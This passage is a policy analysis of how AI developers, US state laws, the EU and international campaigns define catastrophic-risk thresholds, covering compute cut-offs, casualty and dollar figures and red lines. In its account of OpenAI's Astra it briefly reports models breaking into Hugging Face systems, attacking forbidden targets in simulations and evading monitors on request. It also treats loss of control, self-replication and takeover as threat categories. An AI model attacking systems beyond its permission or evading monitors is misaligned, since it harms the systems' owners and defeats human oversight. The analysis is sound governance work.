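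Some of the thresholds became more exact after the rewrite. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. If a combination of computing power and better methods normally improves ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means improving 81-fold in a year. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. If a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic removes important information from the public version of its risk report, the company must get an outside review of the report, but it does not automatically have to pause.

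Anthropic was less exact about how it would recognise that a threshold had been crossed, writing that it could not yet specify in much detail which tests would settle the matter or which safeguards would be enough. It therefore recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that they have contained the risk. In Kaplow's terms this is a standard, which can adapt to new evidence but which someone has to interpret. Anthropic acknowledged that companies might disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and said outside bodies should ultimately judge.

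*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, was cautiously sympathetic. It concluded that honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company would not follow, but that the effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the changes and how other companies reacted. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 policies already let them consider what competitors were doing, and Stelling and colleagues warned that such clauses could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

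### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its framework, promising in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. A critical post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the "High" threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague" and the "Critical" one "extremely high". Less than 17 months later, OpenAI declared that a model had reached the "Critical" threshold.

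A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached this level.

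The announcement led OpenAI to act before it was sure. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model whenever it was used with tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

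The threshold was only one cause of the delay. Earlier that summer, other OpenAI models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to that incident. The causes overlap too much to tell how long the threshold alone would have delayed the model.

On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra Critical. Experts had watched it take control of a computer through a hardened web browser, and gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. It is a matter of judgement whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI took the more cautious view. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

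The framework rated by Stelling and colleagues promised to "halt further development" at this level. OpenAI halted only the parts of its work on Astra that did not meet its new requirements. It continued smaller-scale training and then judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It did not say what probability of severe harm would be low enough, so outsiders could examine the evidence but had no limit to compare it with.

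The published evidence was mixed. In one set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. Further safeguards backed up these refusals. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

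OpenAI announced during the August pause that it would revise the framework again because recent progress required a broader approach. Crossing a threshold led to new safeguards, a delay and a plan to change the rules, but not a lasting halt.

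## Death counts and dollar sums in American AI law, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, legislators in several American states have tried to define AI catastrophe in law, mostly by counting deaths, injuries and dollars. Companies can't rewrite a statute as they can the thresholds they set for themselves, which OpenAI has announced it will rewrite.

### From "mass casualties" to more than 50 people

California's legislature passed the first of these bills, SB 1047, in August 2024. According to an analysis for the California State Senate, an early version required developers to consider whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use it to cause certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without it. These harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks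 on critical infrastructure.

The final bill defined "critical harm" instead, and for cyberattacks it counted mass casualties as well as damage. It set the damage threshold at $500 million without giving a reason for that figure, and did not specify how many casualties are "mass". Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it.

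Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group, whose recommendations became the basis for SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" because it relies on transparency. An early draft set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. The version Newsom signed in September 2025 set it at more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law's opening findings explain why legislators wanted companies to report on their models, but not why they chose either number.

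New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act uses California's figures and drops the prohibition. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

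Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead have protected developers from liability for critical harms, such as the deaths of 100 or more people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Developers could still have faced ordinary negligence claims over fewer deaths.

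| Law or bill | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Publish a framework, assess risks, report incidents |
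| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Publish a framework, report incidents |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | Protection from liability |

New York's amended law halved the casualty threshold but no longer stops anyone from releasing a model, so comparing the thresholds alone would wrongly suggest that the amended version is stricter.

None of these laws explains how its casualty figure relates to its dollar figure. If $1 billion in damage is as bad as 50 casualties, each casualty is equivalent to $20 million in damage. With a threshold of 100 casualties, the figure is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation has recently used a value between these two, roughly $13–14 million per life saved, when weighing the costs of safety rules. But the legislators may not have intended to equate casualties with dollars, and the laws count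 a serious injury the same as a death.

### SB 53's definition, clause by clause

The full text of the law is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation. A risk is "catastrophic" under SB 53 only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is "foreseeable and material".
- A developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
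- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, a frontier model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or evades the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

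Only the third condition contains numbers. "Foreseeable and material" does not specify a probability or a period, so SB 53 has a severity threshold but no risk threshold. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 60 people, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will contribute to one that kills a million. The expected number of deaths is 0.06 a year from the smaller attack and 10 a year from the larger one. The definition doesn't clearly prevent the company from calling the smaller attack a material risk and the larger one too improbable to be material.

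"Materially contribute" is just as open to interpretation. A model that designs a weapon from start to finish plainly contributes materially to the attack, but it is much less clear whether a model that saves the attackers two weeks on a six-month project does. The law also does not define "serious injury", although it specifies that "property" includes intangible property.

The "single incident" condition excludes harm that builds up gradually. If criminals used a model to defraud a million people of $2,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but a court might treat the frauds as a million separate incidents. A peaceful AI takeover would also be hard to fit into the definition, because evading human control is listed but counts only if it comes with the required casualties or losses.

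The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes information that a model provides if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Koessler and colleagues had found it unclear whether a company can point to its competitors' models to show that its own adds little risk, but under California's definition a company cannot do so, at least for information.

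Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. So the state sets the severity threshold, and each company sets its own capability thresholds. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a frontier model, and regularly give the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They must follow their own frameworks, but the law does not require them to stop work on a model because it poses a catastrophic risk.

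### How summaries change the definition

Summaries of SB 53 tend to give its numerical thresholds but omit the conditions attached to them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the casualties and the model's behaviour as alternatives, so a model that escaped its developer's control and hurt nobody would count as a catastrophic risk. Under the statute, it would count only if more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses were also foreseeable.

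CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* omits "serious" from the phrase "death or injury", so 60 people with minor injuries would seem to qualify. Smaller developers of frontier models must report critical incidents and publish basic information about each model, but the article says that only companies making at least $500 million a year must comply. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* replaces "materially contribute to" with "result in", which suggests a model that causes the disaster rather than one that helps with part of it.

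Two of these summaries also change "more than 50" to "50 or more", which hardly matters, but the other changes alter which events the law covers. Three summaries are too few to measure how often people misread the law, but they fit the expectation that people remember a number better than a phrase. They also show that people can agree on the number and still have different definitions in mind.

SB 1047 included an exact figure, but people still argued about the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* reported in 2024 that some of the disagreements came from possible misrepresentations of the bill's text, and that these had influenced its final amendments.

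### Which models the laws cover

SB 53 applies only to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, used the same threshold. So did SB 1047, which covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but a year later he signed SB 53 with the same compute threshold.

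Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, calling its cut-off of 10^26 training operations "an acceptable starting point" while warning that it might miss some powerful models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

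If Anthropic counts operations as the statute does, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold. But the framework, transparency reports and incident reports concern frontier models. The law encourages but does not require developers to report critical incidents involving other models. The definition of catastrophic risk also requires an incident involving a frontier model, so a disaster caused by a model just below the threshold would not count, however many people it killed.

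Anthropic may still publish information about those models, since a company can disclose more than the law requires. But that disclosure is voluntary, and SB 53's findings state that voluntary reporting has not been consistent and sufficient across the industry.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Compute is hard for outsiders to check, and those who relied on these estimates may therefore have thought that the law covered models it did not.

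The cut-off of 10^26 operations will probably become less useful quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that Congress use a cut-off of 10^25 (Quartz, 2026). If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, that tenfold reduction will offset only about 15 months of progress.

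By comparison, the harm figures go out of date slowly. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion loses about a quarter of its value in a decade. SB 53's review procedure reflects this difference. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature would have to make any recommended change, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute figures itself.

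The department must aim for a definition that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. No available indicator meets both requirements well. A developer can't test a model's capabilities before training it. A cut-off based on the developer's revenue or research spending is easier to apply in advance, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Legislators could combine the two, for example by using spending to decide which companies must run tests and the test results to decide which models need safeguards.

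### A $6.3 billion theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported that month, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The loss was more than six times SB 53's dollar figure, so whether the theft meets the law's definition depends on the other conditions.

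The dollar condition is probably the easiest to meet. Cryptocurrency is at least intangible property, and Binance lost it. The theft also looks like a single incident, although the preparation took months.

The next condition depends on whether the tool ran on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is unclear from the published accounts. If it did not, the theft falls outside the definition.

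Even if a frontier model was involved, a lawyer would have to show that it did one of the things the statute lists. One is carrying out a cyberattack or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". But people planned this theft, and the statute does not specify whether supervision by the thieves counts. Another is evading the control of its user. Binance evidently lost control of its tool, but a model that an intruder takes over may not have "evaded" anything, and someone could argue that the intruder had become the user.

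The developer and Binance could also dispute how much the model contributed to the theft. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The developer could cite this to argue that the model's part was small. Binance could answer that a single step is material if the theft would have failed without it. The legal test also includes whether the developer's activities contributed, so how the developer supplied the model to Binance might matter, as might whether it could have foreseen this kind of hijacking.

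The answer matters because SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Most of the other types require someone to have been hurt, or a model to have deceived its own developer. If the theft did not come from a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, the model's developer may have had nothing to report. The public facts don't settle whether it did, and the uncertainty is entirely about the conditions in the legal definition that don't involve numbers.

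### Europe's "systemic risk"

The EU's AI Act defines its most serious category, "systemic risk", without a casualty or dollar figure. The risk must be specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely to products and services built on the models.

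This definition covers harms that SB 53 excludes, such as large-scale discrimination or the gradual manipulation of public opinion, which need not arise from a single incident. But nobody can tell from the text how much harm is "significant". A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, names four systemic risks that developers should always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers themselves define the level at which each risk becomes unacceptable.

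The AI Act also requires developers to report "serious incidents", and a single death can qualify as one. This threshold applies to harm that has already happened, so it isn't comparable to California's 51-death threshold for catastrophic risk. The Act's closer equivalent is systemic risk, which developers must assess and reduce in advance, as they must with catastrophic risk in California. SB 53 also has low thresholds for reporting some incidents. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured, the developer must report it, and if an incident poses an imminent risk of even one death, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

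The European Union is more flexible about which models it covers. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to be covered, but its developer can argue that it is an exception. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A regulator with that power could cover models like the smaller Claude models without new legislation, though developers would find it harder to predict which rules apply to them.

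### Anthropic's draft bill and the "body count"

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would have let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and likely either to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

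The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reported that the court would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

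Much of the press coverage focused on the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) had the harshest headline. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, mentioned the 50 deaths in the headline but not the $1 billion. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that 49 deaths and $999 million of damage were apparently not a problem. Critics in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) accused Anthropic of letting technology firms dictate acceptable "body counts" and put a price on human life.

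Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came directly from California law and would not free companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. He conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds. His statement is reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

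Cimino was right about the number, which had been in force in California since January. It is also far lower than the level of harm Anthropic calls catastrophic in its own policy. The phrase "free kills" is inaccurate because the draft's threshold concerned expected harm, so the government could have acted before 50 people died.

But California uses the number to determine which risks a company must study and disclose, while Anthropic's draft used the same number as the least harm that would let the government ask a court to stop a model. Under the draft, Commerce could not have used this power against a model that seemed likely to kill 40 people, and no other federal agency could have suspended the model either. Readers who saw the number as a permitted death toll had noticed this difference, even if they exaggerated it.

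Cimino's defence also did not mention another change. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk, whereas the draft required one that was foreseeable and "imminent". This change in wording probably matters much more than the change in the death threshold. A biological weapon that terrorists made with a model's help could kill far more than 50 people, so replacing 50 with 10 would seldom change the outcome of a case. Commerce would still have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent, which is hard when nobody knows whether any terrorists are using the model.

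The draft would have given an evaluator who found an imminent risk 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell Commerce, which seems long for a risk described as imminent. Under SB 53, a developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities when it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death.

Cimino compared the proposed court procedure to existing rules for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that those hazards are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI could be irreversible. He also noted that the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wrote that thresholds had always been a compromise between worried people, who want them lower, and companies, which want them higher. He thought complaints that 50 was too high were as valid as they had been before. He also thought the balance of power had since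 shifted, partly because of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

That is a plausible explanation for why legislators chose 50, and a fuller one than the laws themselves provide. If it is correct, there is no technical reason to keep the number when political conditions change. A round number can serve as a focal point that sustains an agreement, but Anthropic reused this one in a new bargain with a different trigger, and many of the people it wanted to persuade did not accept it.

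Apart from the number, safety advocates objected to provisions with more practical effect. The draft would have overridden state laws on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. It would also have let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Hashim compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. That bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, but it sets standards for evaluators. It grew out of an earlier discussion draft that LawAI described as the product of months of intense negotiation between the two representatives.

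Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part about state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough". The vague wording could have done more damage than a poorly chosen casualty figure, because a court that read it broadly might have struck down the state laws that contain the figure.

### Blocking models without a published limit

Anthropic had a reason to want the government's power defined narrowly. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The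 Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes these events and treats the voluntary framework as having become a licensing system in practice.

In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Developers and the public therefore had no published harm, probability or test result they could use to predict or challenge a decision to hold back a model.

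Within a few months, the US saw two opposite approaches. Anthropic's draft set an exact casualty figure, but its procedure was so demanding that critics doubted anyone could use it in time. The Commerce Department removed two leading models from the market without publishing a figure. A vague limit can be powerful when an agency with legal authority interprets it, and companies then want precision, much as the American government did when it faced an international criminal court.

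The Commerce Department's approach is fast, which matters if a model is already helping people attack computer networks. But officials could also use undisclosed criteria to punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Hashim thought Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it.

Mowshowitz proposed a compromise in which the government could block a model first and the company could quickly challenge the order in court. He argued that this would be better than the improvised intervention in June, which he thought had damaged relations with American allies and trust in American technology. A judge would still need a published definition to assess the evidence against. The definition would have to specify how probable the harm must be, which none of the state laws does, but it would not have to use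 a death count.

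## Attempts to agree an international limit on AI, 2023 to 2026

American laws can't stop a developer in another country from training a dangerous model. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have therefore proposed limits that many governments could adopt together.

### A speed limit for training compute

In 2023, one author proposed a limit on AI modelled on the Paris Agreement's temperature goal, arguing that a shared number had helped governments and organisations to coordinate. The limit would keep growth in the training compute of the largest models below 0.2 orders of magnitude, or about 58%, a year until 2050. When the limit was proposed, the compute used for leading models was growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year.

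The author set the starting point at 10^24 operations at the beginning of 2022. The largest training run allowed in year *Y* is then

10^(24 + 0.2 × (*Y* − 2022)) operations.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after training it with an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 operations, or 10^25.45. The formula reaches that figure after 1.45 / 0.2 = 7.2 years, so OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029. If GPT-4 actually took half as many operations as estimated, the wait would have ended a year and a half sooner. Under the formula, nobody could train a model with 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, until January 2027, or one with 10^26, California's threshold, until January 2032.

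The count starts from a past date because, if it began on the day governments signed, a government that wanted a looser limit could get one by delaying the talks while models grew. The limit also applies to each model separately, so outsiders could in principle identify a developer that broke it, which is impossible with a limit on global temperature.

The author did not say how to measure the growth, why 0.2 is the right number or which policies should enforce it. People who disagree about reasons and policies could therefore support the same target, as in the agreements on particulars that Sunstein described. Omitting the reasons probably does little harm, but the target is almost impossible to interpret without a measure.

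The author suggested counting a model's "effective" compute, which includes the operations used to train any earlier model the model was built from and adjusts for better methods. If a new method reaches the same test score with a tenth of the operations, each operation counts as ten. Ho and colleagues later estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, which makes this adjustment very large.

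| What the limit covers | Change allowed in operations each year | Change in effective compute each year |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, 2023 trend | × 3.2 | × 19 |
| Operations | × 1.58 | × 9.5 |
| Effective compute | × 0.26 | × 1.58 |

Two governments could sign the same limit and disagree about whether it allows the industry to grow at all. AI can keep improving quickly if the limit covers only operations, but if it covers effective compute, developers have to cut their largest training runs by about three quarters every year. The estimate that methods improve sixfold a year is uncertain, but even if they improved only twofold, a limit on effective compute would still require developers to cut those runs by a fifth each year.

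Training compute is only an indicator, like the 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide that European officials once paired with a limit of two degrees of warming. Any limit on compute would therefore need regular revision. California and the EU use training compute to decide which models their rules cover, but neither has capped it.

### A 1 in 50,000 chance of losing control

In a late 2024 article for TIME, the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty to limit the danger itself. Its members, including at least the US and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came "too close to loss of control". Developers could still build more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of their model was below, "say, 0.002% per year".

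The proposed treaty sets a risk threshold with a trigger, which neither the companies' frameworks nor the American state laws do. The proposal describes 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000, as the level that people accept for nuclear reactors. But American regulators use several levels, and 0.002% lies between their limit on core damage (1 in 10,000 per reactor-year) and their guideline for a large release of radioactivity (1 in 1,000,000). The treaty's proposers also fear that losing control of AI could kill everyone, which a reactor accident cannot do, so the same probability allows a much greater expected loss for AI.

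If 20 models each reached this limit, and their failures were independent, the chance of losing control of at least one would be about 1% over 25 years.

Nobody can confirm a yearly limit of 1 in 50,000 by watching what happens. When a system runs for *N* years without failing, statisticians can be 95% confident that its yearly chance of failure is below about 3/*N*, so confirming this limit would take 150,000 model-years without a loss of control. Nuclear engineers calculate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but AI developers have no comparable records of how often a model's safeguards fail.

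Forecasts are the other possible source, and they would make the limit hard to meet. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, which averages about 0.005% a year. The AI experts' estimate was 3%, or about 0.04% a year. These estimates cover all AI together, and they measure extinction rather than loss of control, so they don't show that any one model would break the limit. But even the superforecasters put the total risk at more than twice what the treaty would allow from a single model.

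The proposal leaves government AI safety institutes, such as those in Britain, the US and China, to decide where the limit should be. They could replace the probability with capability tests, much as the American nuclear regulator's staff replaced "large release" with limits that engineers could calculate. But the nuclear staff worked for one agency with legal authority, while the institutes belong to competing governments. An institute that declared a threshold crossed would be telling its own country's companies to stop. Even with an agreed test, the real threshold would remain unknown, as it was for the players in the chip game who contributed too little.

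### Red lines without the lines

Other campaigners want governments to agree on red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that would be prohibited whatever their benefits. In 2024 Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing called for several, including one against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, has also signed. By late 2025 it had not published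 the thresholds it promised at Seoul.

The call sets a deadline for agreeing limits on AI but does not define those limits. The organisers give examples but say they endorse none in particular, because scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions. Most of the examples contain at least one word whose meaning negotiators would have to argue over.

| Candidate line | What it would forbid | What it leaves open |
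|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Giving AI launch authority or "critical" command decisions | Which decisions are critical |
| Autonomous weapons | Killing without "meaningful human control" | How much control is meaningful |
| Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance with AI | How many people make it "mass" |
| Impersonation | Deceiving users into thinking an AI is human | Little |
| Persuasion | Using AI that persuades better than experts to manipulate large populations | What separates manipulation from persuasion |
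| Cyberattacks | "Uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Which precautions count as control |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that facilitates their development | How much help counts |
| Self-replication | AI able to copy or "significantly" improve itself without authorisation | How much improvement is significant |
| Termination | AI that people can't shut down at once if they lose control | How to prove this in advance |

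The organisers also propose a line to protect children from sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation.

Governments have already accepted some limits on AI. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. Both concern how people use AI. Limits on the capabilities of AI systems themselves seem harder to agree on, perhaps because companies want many of the same capabilities for ordinary work.

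The organisers cite OpenAI's promise to halt development at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity as a red line that a company had begun to put into practice. But OpenAI had promised to halt only until it had specified good enough safeguards, and it released GPT-6 Astra two days after declaring the model Critical. That condition makes the promise a capability threshold rather than a red line in the organisers' own sense, which is something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". OpenAI could also argue that it had not crossed the proposed line on cyberattacks, because it at first gave the most advanced abilities only to selected testers, so the release was not uncontrolled.

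*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests a way to make red lines testable. Drafters would describe behaviour that is clearly acceptable and behaviour that is clearly not, then work through cases to narrow the grey area between them. An AI system copying itself without approval is a fairly identifiable action, but "power-seeking" is harder to define. The post suggests defining it as an action that gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals", but that might also describe an AI agent renting a faster computer at its user's request.

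Developers would then have to prove before release that their systems will not cross the lines. The post concedes that, for many current language models, they "probably" cannot, because nobody understands well enough how the models work and users keep finding ways around the safeguards. It argues that regulators should set the level of safety people need, whether or not developers know how to reach it. This principle is reasonable, but applied strictly it would keep many existing models off the market. A government might sign a ban on AI that helps people make biological weapons but refuse to require a proof that its own companies can't provide.

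### The complaint that the call is generic

Some critics found the call hard to distinguish from any other appeal for regulation. They saw no natural focal point among its examples and expected vague lines to cause confusion and conflict later. One of the organisers replied that the call is more specific because it is for an international agreement instead of local laws, and for prohibitions instead of mere testing, and because it names the risks. He argued that a threshold need not be natural to be useful, since regulators of dangerous industries could have set their limits ten times higher or lower, and what matters is that they have limits. He added that a technical body could define the details outside the treaty and update them as science advances.

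He was right that an arbitrary number can serve as a focal point, as two degrees did in climate policy, but the call contains no number for people to converge on. His argument about a technical body is stronger, because such a body would let governments keep the prohibition fixed while revising the test. He conceded that negotiating where to draw the lines could be painful.

Supporters of red lines also differ on which ones they want. The organisers report that the same six subjects came up independently at their workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. *Drawing the Line*, published in July 2026 by the human-rights group Global Partners Digital, instead lists biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Only manipulation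 is clearly on both lists, although protecting vulnerable people overlaps with children's safety. The group defines red lines by their effect on human rights and argues that existing law already requires them. Governments would therefore not need to agree on how likely a catastrophe is, but the group's list would do little to prevent an AI takeover.

The campaign hoped that governments would endorse initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define more at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July. By the end of the year, the UN General Assembly might then invite negotiations, or a group of willing countries might start them. The organisers' own suggested timetable therefore ends with talks opening, although the campaign called for an agreement to be operational by then.

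Diplomats, officials and campaigners met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026) lists red lines among the priorities for global action, alongside safety, capacity and transparency, but reports no agreement on any specific red line. In early December, less than four weeks before its deadline, the campaign looks very unlikely to get an enforceable agreement in time. Governments took 18 years to get from the word "dangerous" in Article 2 of the climate treaty to a limit of two degrees, so missing a deadline after 15 months would be weak evidence that red lines are impossible.

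### One word, several limits

In October 2025 another group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on "superintelligence" alone, which they described as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes their demand that the ban last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be developed "safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in".

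This definition sets the limit far above what most people would call a capable machine, which probably made it easier to sign. It includes no test for whether a system is approaching the limit, and it would be hard to enforce because a system that outperforms everyone at everything may also be able to hide its abilities. The conditions for lifting the ban are also vague, since the signatories did not specify how many scientists make a consensus or how much public support counts as strong.

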